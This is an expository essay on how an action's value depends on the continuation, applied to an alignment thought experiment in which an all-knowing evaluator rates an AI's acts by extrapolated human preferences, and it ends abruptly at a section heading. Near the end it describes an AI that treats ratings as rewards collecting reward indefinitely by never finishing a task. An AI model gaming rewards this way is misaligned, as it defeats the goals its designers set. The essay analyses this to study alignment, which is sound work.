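# How the Value of an AI's Present Action Depends on What It Will Do Next

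## Actions, policies and the value of what comes next

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situations in which it will make the next ones. The value of an early choice usually depends on the choices that follow. In chess, the same queen sacrifice is a good move if the player follows through with the attack and a bad one if she does not.

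Reinforcement learning and moral philosophy have both studied how the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical rewards, defines exactly what an action is worth given how the program will act afterwards. Moral philosophers have long argued about which consequences make an act right. Both fields bear on a thought experiment in which an all-knowing evaluator rates each action open to an AI by what people would want after ideal reflection, and the AI takes the action with the highest rating. Readers need some vocabulary from both fields to follow it.

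### Agents, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, divides the world into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment responds with a new state s′ and a number, the reward.

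One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office and runs on a battery with two levels, high and low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Searching yields more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery may drain it, and then someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. The probability P(s′|s, a) of each next state depends only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future.

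The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on. Where a task has an end, the return can be a plain sum. Where it has none, the sum may be infinite, so theorists shrink later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. This is *discounting*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The choice of γ can reverse a decision. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent chooses between two repeating loops, one with rewards of 1 and then 0, the other with rewards of 0 and then 2. The first is better if γ is below 0.5 and the second is better if it is above. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the agent's later actions matter only when γ is higher.

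A *policy*, written π, is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it may meet, including situations that may never arise. Formally, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The *continuation* is everything the agent does after the action being judged, which depends on its policy and on how the environment responds. Sutton and Barto treat it as obvious that future rewards depend on what the agent will do, so they define the value of an action only relative to a policy.

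### Two values for one action

An *action value* is the expected return, or total of what matters, if the agent takes a given action now and a specified continuation follows. The *on-policy value*, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Action a need not be one that π would select, so Qπ also covers departures from the agent's usual behavior. The *optimal value*, Q*(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the best possible policy from then on.

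Both satisfy what the field calls Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the notation of Poole and Mackworth, whose textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for getting from s to s′ by way of a, and the equations come out as follows:

Qπ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′|s, a) × { R(s, a, s′) + γ × Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) Qπ(s′, a′) }

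Q*(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′|s, a) × { R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) }

For each state the action might lead to, both equations add the reward for getting there to the discounted value of being there, then weight the sum by the probability of that state and total the results. They differ only in how they calculate the value of being in the next state. Qπ averages the values of the agent's possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each, while Q* uses the value of the best next action, however unlikely this agent is to take it.

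Q appears on both sides of each equation, but in a finite problem with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies all the equations. There is one equation and one unknown for each pair of state and action. For Qπ, though, the policy must be fixed before anyone can compute the values.

The two values can differ widely even when the state, the action and the immediate reward are the same. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9. Any move out of one special cell gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, where trying to step off the grid gives a reward of −1. If the agent moves at random, its expected return from the special cell is 8.8, which is less than the immediate reward of 10 because the agent will then probably run into the edge. Under the best policy, the expected return is 24.4, because the agent goes straight back to the special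 cell and collects 10 again every fifth step.

Qπ and Q* also differ in how people find them. An observer can estimate Qπ by averaging the returns that followed each action in each state, and these averages converge on the true values as the number of visits grows. Solving for Q* directly requires an accurate model of the environment, a state with the Markov property and a lot of computation. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day, so practitioners approximate Q* instead.

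An agent with the correct table of Q* values can choose the action with the highest value in each state without looking ahead, because that value already includes the expected long-run reward. But the value is an accurate forecast only if the agent keeps choosing the best action at every later step.

### A worked example: building a powerful tool

Suppose an AI can choose whether to build a powerful tool. Not building it is worth 2 and ends the task. Building it brings no immediate reward but leads to a second choice, where using the tool well is worth 10 and using it badly is worth −20. Let p be the probability that the AI's policy uses the tool well. We can ignore discounting (γ = 1) because the task ends within two steps.

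The calculation runs backwards from the second choice. Once the tool exists, the AI's prospects are worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

Building brings no immediate reward, so Qπ(build) is also 30p − 20, while Qπ(leave) is 2. Building is better if 30p − 20 is greater than 2, so p must exceed 22/30, or about 0.73.

| Probability of good use (p) | Qπ(build) | Qπ(leave) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
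| 1.0 | 10 | 2 | build |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | build |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | leave |
| 0.5 | −5 | 2 | leave |
| 0.0 | −20 | 2 | leave |

So the same act is right for an AI with p = 0.9 and wrong for one with p = 0.5, although the tool, the world and the stakes are identical. At p = 0.7, building has a positive value but is still the wrong choice because leaving is worth more. The threshold also rises with the harm from bad use. If that harm were 200 instead of 20, p would have to exceed 202/210, about 0.96. Discounting matters much less here, since γ = 0.9 raises the threshold only to about 0.74.

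The optimal value reflects none of this. Q*(build) is 10 for every AI in the table, including the one that is certain to misuse the tool, because the maximum is the value of good use, whether or not the AI will use the tool well. People disagree about which continuation a judge should assume.

Someone might refuse to count the later misuse against the building at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of views on which consequences decide what is right) describes a case that could support this. A man gives a friend steak knives, and their pattern unforeseeably reminds her of something horrible her husband did, so she kills her husband with them. Most people, and the law, would treat her act as the cause of death, not the gift, because her act was voluntary and came between the gift and the death. A consequentialist could likewise count only an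 act's "proximate" consequences, which would exclude the death from the consequences of the gift, though the entry says no one is known to have developed this position.

The rule gives the wrong answer for the tool. It would exclude good later use along with bad, so building would be worth 0, less than leaving, even for an AI that was certain to use the tool well. No investment could ever be worthwhile under this rule. The cases also differ because the knives are a gift to another person, whereas the AI that builds the tool will use it itself.

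### Where the numbers come from: extrapolated preferences

In reinforcement learning the designer supplies the rewards, and Sutton and Barto warn that these rewards must express what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The numbers in the thought experiment come from *extrapolated preferences*, which are what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better.

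The best-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, and in that sense he already wants box B.

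The extrapolation can take into account who a person hopes to become, as well as facts. Fred may wish to kill a man he hates and also hope to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. For humanity as a whole, the proposal also considers what people would wish if they had "grown up farther together", and says the AI should act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

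Later wiki pages presented this more systematically. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some self-control. In its example, nearly everyone would, on reflection, want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave them alone on that question. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong names academic forerunners, including the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman and the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which hold that what is good for people is what a better-informed adviser would want for them.

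These preferences usually rank outcomes. LessWrong's page describes extrapolated volition as a function over possible states of the world and as a theory of "what outcomes we should want". But Arbital refers to what people would want the AI to do, and Yudkowsky at one point asks for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". A piece of code is a whole program, which is closer to a policy than to a single act. Either way, using these preferences to rate one action requires a further step.

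With Fred, the step is so short that it is easy to miss. He opens the box, the diamond is there or it isn't, and nothing he does afterwards matters. With the tool, the step is most of the work of evaluating the act. Suppose ideal reflection settles that good use is better than no tool, and no tool is better than bad use. That ordering doesn't fix a threshold for p, since it is equally consistent with bad use being worth −20 or −200, so reflection must also settle how much each outcome is worth. Even the exact amounts 10, 2 and −20 don't determine p, which is a fact about the AI. Rating the act of building requires combining the worth of each outcome with its probability given both the act *and* the continuation.

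Yudkowsky saw a related difficulty in his own proposal. The extrapolation predicts a future that its own output will greatly affect, and in 2004 he was still considering an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite recursion.

### Three meanings of "good action"

People call an action good for its actual result, for its expected result given what the agent knows, or for its expected result given what an ideal judge knows. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how these standards can differ. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak bus accident. The result is terrible, but Alice chose well given what she knew, and a judge who knew the true odds would agree. Don feeds his little sister rotten meat, not knowing that it makes people ill. He also acts reasonably given what he knows, but a better-informed judge would have foreseen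 the illness.

An ideal judge, who knows every fact, may still not know how an act will turn out. Douglas Portmore, who edits PhilPapers' annotated bibliography page *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism*, imagines a die that already lies under a cup with the six facing up. A player may pay six dollars to have the cup lifted, and receives twelve if the die shows a six. On the player's evidence, the chance of a six is one in six, so the gamble is worth two dollars and he should decline. But the die has already landed on a six, so a judge who knows the facts knows that he should pay. Portmore adds that if the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact yet about what an act would lead to, only a range of outcomes with different probabilities. In that case, even a judge who knows every fact can only form an expectation, and the actual outcome may be worse.

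The AI's estimate of the value of building the tool can differ from both the expected value under its actual policy and the actual result. Suppose the AI believes it would use the tool well with probability 0.95, but under its policy the probability is 0.5. The AI values building at 8.5, while a judge who knows the policy values it at −5. If the AI builds the tool and happens to use it well, the actual result is 10. The AI's estimate was wrong because it was mistaken about its own policy. If the policy were deterministic, p would be 1 or 0, and a judge who knew the policy would also know the result.

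Qπ, as defined above, is the kind of value an ideal judge would assign, because it depends on the true probabilities and the true policy, whether or not the agent knows them. Nobody can consult such a judge, but most consequentialists don't think this counts against the standard. They offer it as a test of which acts are right, not as a method for choosing them, much as the laws of physics determine a golf ball's path without the golfer having to calculate it. An AI that acts on an all-knowing evaluator's ratings, however, uses the test to choose its acts.

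## The oracle thought experiment and its circularity

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, use the oracle thought experiment in informal discussion to set aside a large difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to write down human values. They suppose that an all-knowing evaluator could rate actions perfectly, and ask what could still go wrong.

One problem is that an act may have no definite rating until the AI's later actions are settled, and those depend on the evaluator's later ratings.

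### The experiment step by step

The AI starts in some situation with a finite list of possible acts. The evaluator knows the state of the world, the laws that govern it, the AI's program and everyone's extrapolated preferences. It gives each act a number. The AI takes the act with the highest number, using a fixed rule to break ties. The world then changes, the AI has a new list of acts, and the evaluator rates those too.

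The AI needs no values or foresight of its own for this, because it only compares numbers. Only the order of the ratings within each list matters, so the AI would behave the same if the evaluator added 100 to every rating on one list.

The procedure works perfectly when nothing follows the choice, as with Fred and his two boxes. The evaluator knows which box holds the diamond and rates that box higher.

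### Rating worlds and rating actions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar design in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his blog on AI control. He starts with a utility function U that gives a number to each possible world w, namely how good he would judge w to be after "an idealized process of reflection". A powerful AI could then take the action a with the highest value of

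E[U(w) | do(a)],

the expected value of U if the AI does a. But this formula doesn't specify which probabilities the AI should give to the possible worlds, or what exactly it means to suppose that the AI does a. These are questions in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should determine choices.

Christiano therefore applies the same reflection to actions. His second function, U′(a), is how good he would judge the action a to be after idealized reflection, and the AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. It uses an expected value because it doesn't know what the reflection would conclude, whereas in the oracle experiment it receives the ratings.

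The change is meant to delegate decision theory to the judges. If there is a right way to interpret do(a), they can find it during their reflection, and nobody has to build an answer into the AI beforehand. Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat and that the AI must still reason about what its actions will lead to. But he thinks the change avoids committing in advance to a definition that may be wrong.

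He also suggests that U′ may be easier to define than U. Possible worlds are enormous, and to judge one properly people might have to think for so long that they became very different people. He writes that actions are "close to home". He acknowledges the objection that judging an action usually requires knowing its consequences, but replies that the judges need only be as wise as the AI. If an action would please them because of some remote effect, but the AI can't anticipate this, their approval can't influence its choice. He adds that foreseeing the consequences of today's actions seems to require far less wisdom than taking charge of the entire future.

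This reply deals with ignorance, but even if the judges could foresee perfectly what would follow from any complete course of conduct, they couldn't rate the AI's first act without knowing which course the AI would take after it. An early act is also less local than it looks, because its consequences include those of everything the AI does later. If the AI will act for a long time, the judges have to consider most of a possible world after all.

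In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares an agent that maximizes a utility function with an AI that picks the action its human operator would consider good upon reflection. He notes that a formal version of the second design would have to define "the operator" and "upon reflection". It would also have to define what the operator assumes about the AI's next actions. If the overseer has ordinary human limits, the AI's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the overseer and the AI allows, as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* points out.

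### How the ratings come to depend on each other

A small example shows how much the later ratings can matter. An AI has to protect a village from floods. It can first survey the ground, which reduces the total value by 1, or skip the survey. Then it builds either a wall or an earth bank. A wall is worth 12 on clay and −4 on sand, while a bank is worth 5 on either. The ground is clay. The evaluator knows this, but the AI thinks clay and sand are equally likely.

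If the evaluator rates both choices, it will direct the AI to the wall at the second choice, with or without a survey. Skipping the survey is therefore worth 12 and surveying is worth 11, so the AI should skip the survey.

Now suppose the evaluator rates only the first choice and the AI makes the second on its own. Without a survey, the AI values the wall at 4, the average of 12 and −4, so it builds the bank, and skipping is worth only 5. Surveying is still worth 11, because it reveals the clay and the AI then builds the wall, so this time the AI should survey. The ground, people's preferences and the evaluator's knowledge are the same in both versions, but the correct rating for skipping falls from 12 to 5 because the evaluator won't be there to advise on the next choice.

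Each rating depends on what the AI does afterward, which depends on later ratings. This dependence becomes circular when a later rating also depends on an earlier one. For example, the AI may return to a situation it has been in before, so the rating of an act there depends partly on itself. The AI may also learn something from the present rating that changes what it does later. Even without such a loop, an evaluator that computes its ratings by simulating its own future ratings may never finish if there is always another step to simulate.

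The experiment requires a self-consistent set of ratings, meaning one that remains true once the AI acts on it. If there are several such sets, something has to select one.

### When the circle closes

If the task has a last step, the evaluator can work backwards from it. Nothing follows the last act, so its rating is just the expected worth of the result. The AI will take the top-rated act there, so the evaluator knows what reaching that situation is worth and can rate the acts one step earlier. Ties don't affect the earlier ratings, because tied acts are worth the same. Repeating this back to the first step gives exactly one set of ratings, the optimal values Q*.

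In the example of the powerful tool, an AI that obeys the ratings at the second step is certain to use the tool well, so building it is worth 10.

Many tasks have no last step for the evaluator to work backward from, but discounting can take its place. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the discount factor γ is below 1, and the Markov property holds. Suppose also that the evaluator correctly rates how each action will turn out for this AI, which is the action's on-policy value Qπ, and that the AI's policy π chooses an action with the highest rating in every state. Then Qπ equals Q*, the value under an optimal policy.

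The proof begins with the Bellman equation for Qπ, which uses the average value of the actions that π may take in the next state, s′. But π takes only actions with the highest value there, so the average equals the maximum:

Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) Qπ(s′, a′) = max over a′ of Qπ(s′, a′)

Putting the maximum in place of the average gives

Qπ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′|s, a) × { R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Qπ(s′, a′) }

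This is the Bellman optimality equation, with Qπ where Q* stood before.

The equation has only one solution. Suppose two tables of values both satisfy it, and let D be the largest difference between them for any state and action. In each possible next state, the maximum in one table differs from the maximum in the other by at most D, so the right-hand sides of the equation differ by at most γD. Each table's values equal its right-hand sides, so D is also at most γD. Because γ is below 1, D must be 0, which means the two tables are the same.

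A solution also always exists. Starting from any table, we can repeatedly use the right-hand side to compute a new one. The change from one table to the next is at most γ times the previous change, so the tables converge to a solution. With γ = 0.9, the change after fifty rounds is at most about half a percent of the first.

Under these conditions, it makes no difference whether the evaluator assumes that the AI will behave as it actually will or as well as possible, because an AI that always obeys true ratings behaves as well as possible.

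The proof requires the AI to choose well in every state, including states it never reaches. An AI that would misuse the tool if it had one is right, by its own Qπ, to leave the tool unbuilt, and it never takes a lower-rated act on the path it actually follows. But its policy is bad, because it would choose misuse in the state where the tool exists. Checking only the acts the AI takes would miss this.

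The proof also assumes that the later act can respond to the earlier one, that distant rewards count for less, and that the world reacts only to what the AI does. Without these assumptions, the result can fail.

### Two plans that both come true

An AI chooses between A and B twice in a row. Choosing A both times is worth 4, choosing B both times is worth 10, and choosing one of each is worth nothing.

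Suppose the evaluator forecasts that the second act will be A, and keeps this forecast fixed while it rates the first. It rates A at 4 and B at 0, so the AI takes A. At the second choice, A is worth 4 and B is worth nothing, so the AI takes A again. The forecast has come true and the ratings were accurate, but people get 4 when they could have had 10. If the evaluator had forecast B, that forecast would have come true as well.

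| What the evaluator assumes about the second act | Rating of A first | Rating of B first | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whatever the first act is | 4 | 0 | AA, worth 4 |
| B, whatever the first act is | 0 | 10 | BB, worth 10 |
| The better reply to the first act | 4 | 10 | BB, worth 10 |

An evaluator that knows everything still can't determine which forecast to make, because the AI's second act depends on the ratings the evaluator gives. If the AI can act at random, there is a third self-consistent forecast, in which it chooses A with probability 5/7 at each step. When the chance of A at the other step is 5/7, A and B are both worth 20/7, or about 2.9, so the AI is indifferent between them and may as well choose A with probability 5/7 itself. This is worse than either definite plan.

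The bad forecast, that the second act will be A, fails if the second act can depend on the first. If the AI takes B first, a second act of B yields 10 and A yields nothing, so it would take B again. Taking B first is therefore worth 10, which is more than taking A first is worth, and only BB is self-consistent. In the earlier version, the evaluator's forecast was true, but the evaluator also used it to judge what would happen if the AI took B first, a case in which it would have been false.

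Sometimes, though, the second act can't respond to the first. Two copies of the AI might each make one of the choices at the same moment, without communicating. Each copy then has to treat the other's act as given, and AA and BB are both self-consistent. Game theorists call this a coordination game. An evaluator that rates both choices can issue either the ratings that lead to AA or the ones that lead to BB, and both sets would be equally true. It issues the BB ratings because BB is better for people.

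### A button that can always wait

A button gives the AI a reward of 1 the first time the AI presses it, on whatever day that happens, and nothing after that. There is no discounting and no last day.

Pressing today is worth 1. Waiting is also worth 1 under Q*, because the best continuation is to press later and receive the same payment. The two acts therefore tie every day. If the AI's rule is to wait when the ratings tie, it waits forever and gets nothing. AI theorists call this the procrastination paradox. Every rating is true in the sense that waiting would be worth 1 if the AI then followed the best continuation, but under this rule it never does.

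The optimality equation no longer rules out even absurd ratings. For waiting, it becomes

Q(wait) = max{1, Q(wait)},

and every number from 1 upwards is a solution. A rating of 5 for waiting satisfies the equation perfectly, although nothing the AI could do would ever earn 5. With γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is multiplied by 0.9 and the only solution is 0.9. Pressing is then better, and the AI presses at once.

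If an AI waits whenever the ratings tie, the evaluator cannot correctly rate waiting by what that AI will actually do. Suppose the AI would press on day 10. It would do this only if waiting that day were worth less than pressing, which means that it would never press on any later day. But then waiting on day 11 would also be worth nothing, so it would press on day 11, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every day, so the AI never presses. But then waiting is worth nothing today, so the AI presses today, which is also a contradiction.

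Having the AI press when the ratings tie solves the problem for this button, but not for one whose reward grows slightly each day. Suppose the reward is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on, always less than 1. Waiting is then strictly better every day, so the ratings never tie and an AI that follows them never presses. There is no best policy, because whatever day the AI picks, the next day is better. Discounting rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day solves this problem too, and the best day to press is then the third.

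However, the evaluator can't discount future benefits just because doing so makes the calculation work. If people would, on reflection, care as much about a benefit in a hundred years as about one today, then discounted ratings misstate their preferences. With γ = 0.9, a benefit fifty days away counts for about half a percent as much as the same benefit today. A γ much closer to 1 would distort their preferences less in the short run, but any γ below 1 makes benefits far enough in the future count for almost nothing.

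### An AI that defies the forecast

Suppose an AI reads a forecast of whether it will next go left or right, and then always does the opposite, so no definite forecast is true once the AI has read it.

Showing the AI only the rating and keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because the AI can infer the forecast from the rating. Suppose the AI knows that its present act is worth 7 if it goes left next and 3 if it goes right. If the rating is 7, the AI infers that the evaluator expects it to go left, so it goes right and the act is worth 3. If the rating is 3, it goes left and the act is worth 7.

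The evaluator knows everything relevant, including exactly how the AI would react to each number the evaluator might show it. If the evaluator shows the AI a 7, it knows that the true value is 3. But telling the AI that the value is 3 would change what the AI does next, which would make 3 false too.

The AI in the original experiment takes the top-rated act, so it isn't contrary. But people may see the ratings and cause the same trouble. If the evaluator recommends a road because it will be empty, and enough drivers follow the recommendation, the road will be full.

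A forecast can sometimes remain true after the AI reads it if the forecast is a probability. Suppose an AI reads a forecast that it will go left with probability q, and then goes left with probability 1 − q. A forecast of one half is then true, which gives a rating of 5 in the example above. A true forecast always exists if the AI's behavior changes smoothly with the forecast, but may not exist if the behavior jumps. For example, an AI that goes left when q is one half or less and right otherwise makes every forecast false. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about agents that consult them, avoid this problem by answering at random in such cases.

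The evaluator could also forecast what the AI would do if nobody showed it the forecast. That question has a definite answer even for a contrary AI. But once the AI reads the forecast, it is no longer in the situation the forecast describes.

### Rating whole policies

All these difficulties arise because the evaluator rates an act when the rest of the AI's conduct is still open. It could rate complete policies instead. A policy already includes what the AI would do in every later situation, so there is no continuation left to assume. If P(w|π) is the probability that policy π leads to the world w, the value of the policy is

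V(π) = Σ over w of P(w|π) × U(w),

and the AI adopts the policy with the highest value.

Rating policies solves the coordination problem, because the policy that leads to BB is worth 10 and no other policy is worth more. It also solves the first version of the button problem. Pressing on any particular day is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0, so the evaluator no longer rates procrastination as highly as action. It doesn't help with the button that is worth more each day, which still has no best policy. The contrary AI has a definite policy, which is to do the opposite of whatever forecast it reads. The evaluator can rate that policy as long as the forecast the AI will see is settled.

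The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. An AI with two possible acts in each of ten situations has 1,024 deterministic policies to choose from, and with a hundred situations it has about 10³⁰. Only an all-knowing evaluator could rate that many. Rating policies also gives up the advantage that Christiano hoped for in U′, because judging a complete policy means judging everything the AI will ever bring about.

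The policies must also be complete. A chess adviser might say, "Open with the queen's pawn, see what your opponent does, and then ask me again." That plan is sensible, but its value depends on what the adviser will say next time, so rating it brings back the original circularity.

The best policy and the best act can also conflict. Suppose other drivers know that a self-driving car always gives way, so they constantly cut in front of it. A policy of giving way less often might be better overall, because fewer drivers would cut in. But once another car has cut in, giving way may still be the better act. An evaluator that rates policies would then recommend not giving way, even though it would rate that act lower if it considered that moment alone. The proof for discounted problems doesn't cover this case, because the other drivers respond to the car's policy as well as to what it does.

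### Stating the continuation

Another solution is to keep rating acts but say what each rating assumes. The evaluator could choose a reference policy μ in advance and rate each act by what would happen if the AI followed μ afterwards. This avoids the circularity because μ doesn't depend on the ratings.

The ratings may then be wrong as predictions, because at the next step the AI will again take the top-rated act, which may not be the one μ would take. But this error is often harmless, because by a standard result in reinforcement learning, an AI that always takes the top-rated act under μ does at least as well as μ itself in problems with a last step, or in discounted problems that meet the conditions of the proof.

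The coordination problem shows both the guarantee and its limits. Let μ be the policy of always taking A. The evaluator rates A at 4 and B at 0 for the first act, so the AI takes A twice and gets 4, the same as under μ. But the evaluator also rates second acts, and if the AI had taken B first, the top-rated second act would be B. If the evaluator now uses this improved policy as its reference, it rates taking B first at 10, and the AI takes B twice after only two rounds of rating. This procedure is called policy iteration in reinforcement learning, and it always reaches an optimal policy in a finite problem with discounting.

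However, someone has to choose the reference policy, and a poor choice can give poor results for at least the first round. Until the process settles, each set of ratings is also based on an AI that behaves differently from the one that will act on them.

### Rating outcomes

The evaluator could instead go back to Christiano's U and rate only complete worlds. A complete world includes everything the AI ever did, so its rating is definite. But the AI must then work out which worlds each of its acts would probably lead to, which requires predicting its own later acts. The AI now faces the circularity that the evaluator faced, and it knows much less than the evaluator. In the flood example, the AI would know that a wall on clay is worth 12, but not that the ground is clay.

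Outcome ratings also have to apply to the outcome itself, not just to what the AI can see of it. *against rewards over observations* describes a thought experiment in which a moral and intelligent person, given unlimited time to think, rates single images from an AI's camera. The essay argues that even with this judge, it may be impossible to find rewards that make most of the AI's optimal policies desirable if the AI plans far ahead and its camera shows only part of the world. Two very different worlds can produce the same image, so a rating of the image can't favor one world over the other.

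Rating worlds has one advantage that Christiano takes seriously. A powerful AI probably won't work by listing its possible acts and rating each one, since it also has to decide what to think about and how. He suggests that maximizing expected U might be a useful principle for organizing all the parts of such a system, and says on Arbital that it isn't clear whether maximizing expected U′ could replace it. A rating of worlds gives every part of the system the same goal at every time, while ratings of acts do this only if they are all based on the same continuation.

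A defender of U′ could reply that idealized reflection should settle this question too. The judges would consider what to assume about later acts, just as they would consider decision theory, and the AI would act on their conclusion. This seems right for some of the problems, since sensible judges would give the ratings that lead to BB and would tell the AI to press the button. But the judges can't, by reflecting, find a true and definite forecast for an AI that will defy any forecast it reads, or a best day to press a button when pressing it a day later is always better.

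### When a reward for a single act is correct

Even a perfect judge of actions could not give a designer a single correct reward for every action, because a rating of an action is correct only given what will be done afterward. In the flood example, skipping the survey was correctly rated at both 12 and 5, depending on who would make the next choice.

How the AI uses the rating also matters. In the oracle experiment, the AI takes the top-rated act, and each rating is an action value that already includes the expected future. An ordinary reinforcement learning program tries to maximize its return. If its designer uses the evaluator's ratings as rewards, the program counts the same future benefits again at every step.

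*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar confusion in real systems. Methods for learning people's goals tend to assign high reward to states from which people expect good things later, even if those states are worth nothing in themselves. The learned reward then mixes up what people want with the means of getting it.

This can reverse a decision. For example, an AI might have a choice between finishing a task at once with a result worth 10 and taking a three-step route to a result worth 4. The evaluator rates finishing at 10 and each step of the long route at 4, because that is the value of the result it leads to. An AI that takes the top-rated act finishes at once, but one that adds up its ratings without discounting prefers the long route, which totals 12.

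Discounting doesn't prevent this. Suppose the AI can put off a task worth 10 indefinitely, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The evaluator correctly rates finishing today at 10 and waiting a day at 9. But an AI that treats these ratings as rewards can collect 9 every day by never finishing, and these rewards add up to 90 even after discounting.

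## Judging an act by the best future or by the likely one

Moral philosophers disagree about whether to judge an act by what the agent could do afterwards or by what the agent would in fact do. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in a 1986 paper. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, had described a similar case in 1978.

In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student needs comments on a paper she will soon present as a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to review it and does so, she will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, she will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If he agrees but doesn't write the review, she will get no offer. He is able to write the review, but he wouldn't write it if he agreed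 to.

*Actualists* say that he should decline. They hold that a person ought to do something if the result would be better than if she did anything else at that time. *Possibilists* say that he should accept. They hold that a person ought to do something if it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life.

This case has the same structure as the powerful tool example. Suppose the three outcomes are again worth 10, 2 and −20. Possibilists judge accepting by its optimal value Q*, which is 10, and actualists judge it by its on-policy value Qπ, which is −20.

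Both sides agree about what Procrastinate can do and what he would do, but they disagree about which of the things he can do count as options when we ask what he ought to do. The debate also matters to people who aren't consequentialists, since it arises on any moral theory that gives people some reason to bring about good results.

### Arguments against possibilism

Doing what possibilists say one should do may cause a disaster. Suppose that the student would take her own life if she got no job offer. Possibilists would still say that Procrastinate ought to accept, however terrible the result, because their verdict doesn't depend on what he would do next.

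Some possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if he wouldn't write it. This reply gives him sensible guidance, but only by relying on the same prediction that actualists use. The two sides then disagree only about whether he does anything wrong by declining.

Actualists also argue that a friend who knows Procrastinate well would tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to. Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson answer that the friend's own obligation is to do the best *she* can. Procrastinate won't write the review whatever she says, so the best she can do is to get him to decline, even if that means giving false advice. Feldman gives the example of an ornery child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn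 right, even though that is what he ought to do.

The comparison isn't exact, though, because people mislead the child into doing what he ought to do, whereas Procrastinate's friend would mislead him into doing what possibilists think he ought not to do. If Feldman is right, the evaluator in the oracle experiment might also have to choose between the true rating and the rating with the best effect.

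Christopher Woodard's objection uses a case about self-interest. The best plan for Smith is to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway. Unless moral reasons work differently from self-interested ones, Woodard argues, it is just as hard to believe that Procrastinate should accept. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, agrees that the two kinds of reason work alike. He thinks both depend on what a person can control, and Smith can control whether she boards. This answer is consistent, but it implies that Smith ought to buy a ticket she won't use.

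Possibilism can also be too permissive. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who can play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and can give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way. The two plans are equally good, but if he reads Singer he will give the money, and if he plays games he will spend it on more games. Possibilists have to allow him to play, because playing belongs to one of the best plans. For the same reason, they would have to let the AI with the button wait every day.

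### Arguments against actualism

Actualists hold that Procrastinate's unreliability frees him from an obligation that a more reliable professor would have, even if the only reason he wouldn't write the review is that he already intends not to. Possibilists object that nobody should escape an obligation just by being disposed to do wrong.

Actualists reply that the student would lose her job if he ignored his disposition. Accepting is part of both the best plan open to him and the worst, and he would carry out the worst. They can add that he is to blame for being someone who wouldn't write the review. That answers part of the objection, because we can blame him for his character without asking him to make a promise he would break.

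A more violent example is harder for actualists. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today, even though the only reason for that killing is what he would otherwise choose to do tomorrow.

### Accepting and writing, but not accepting

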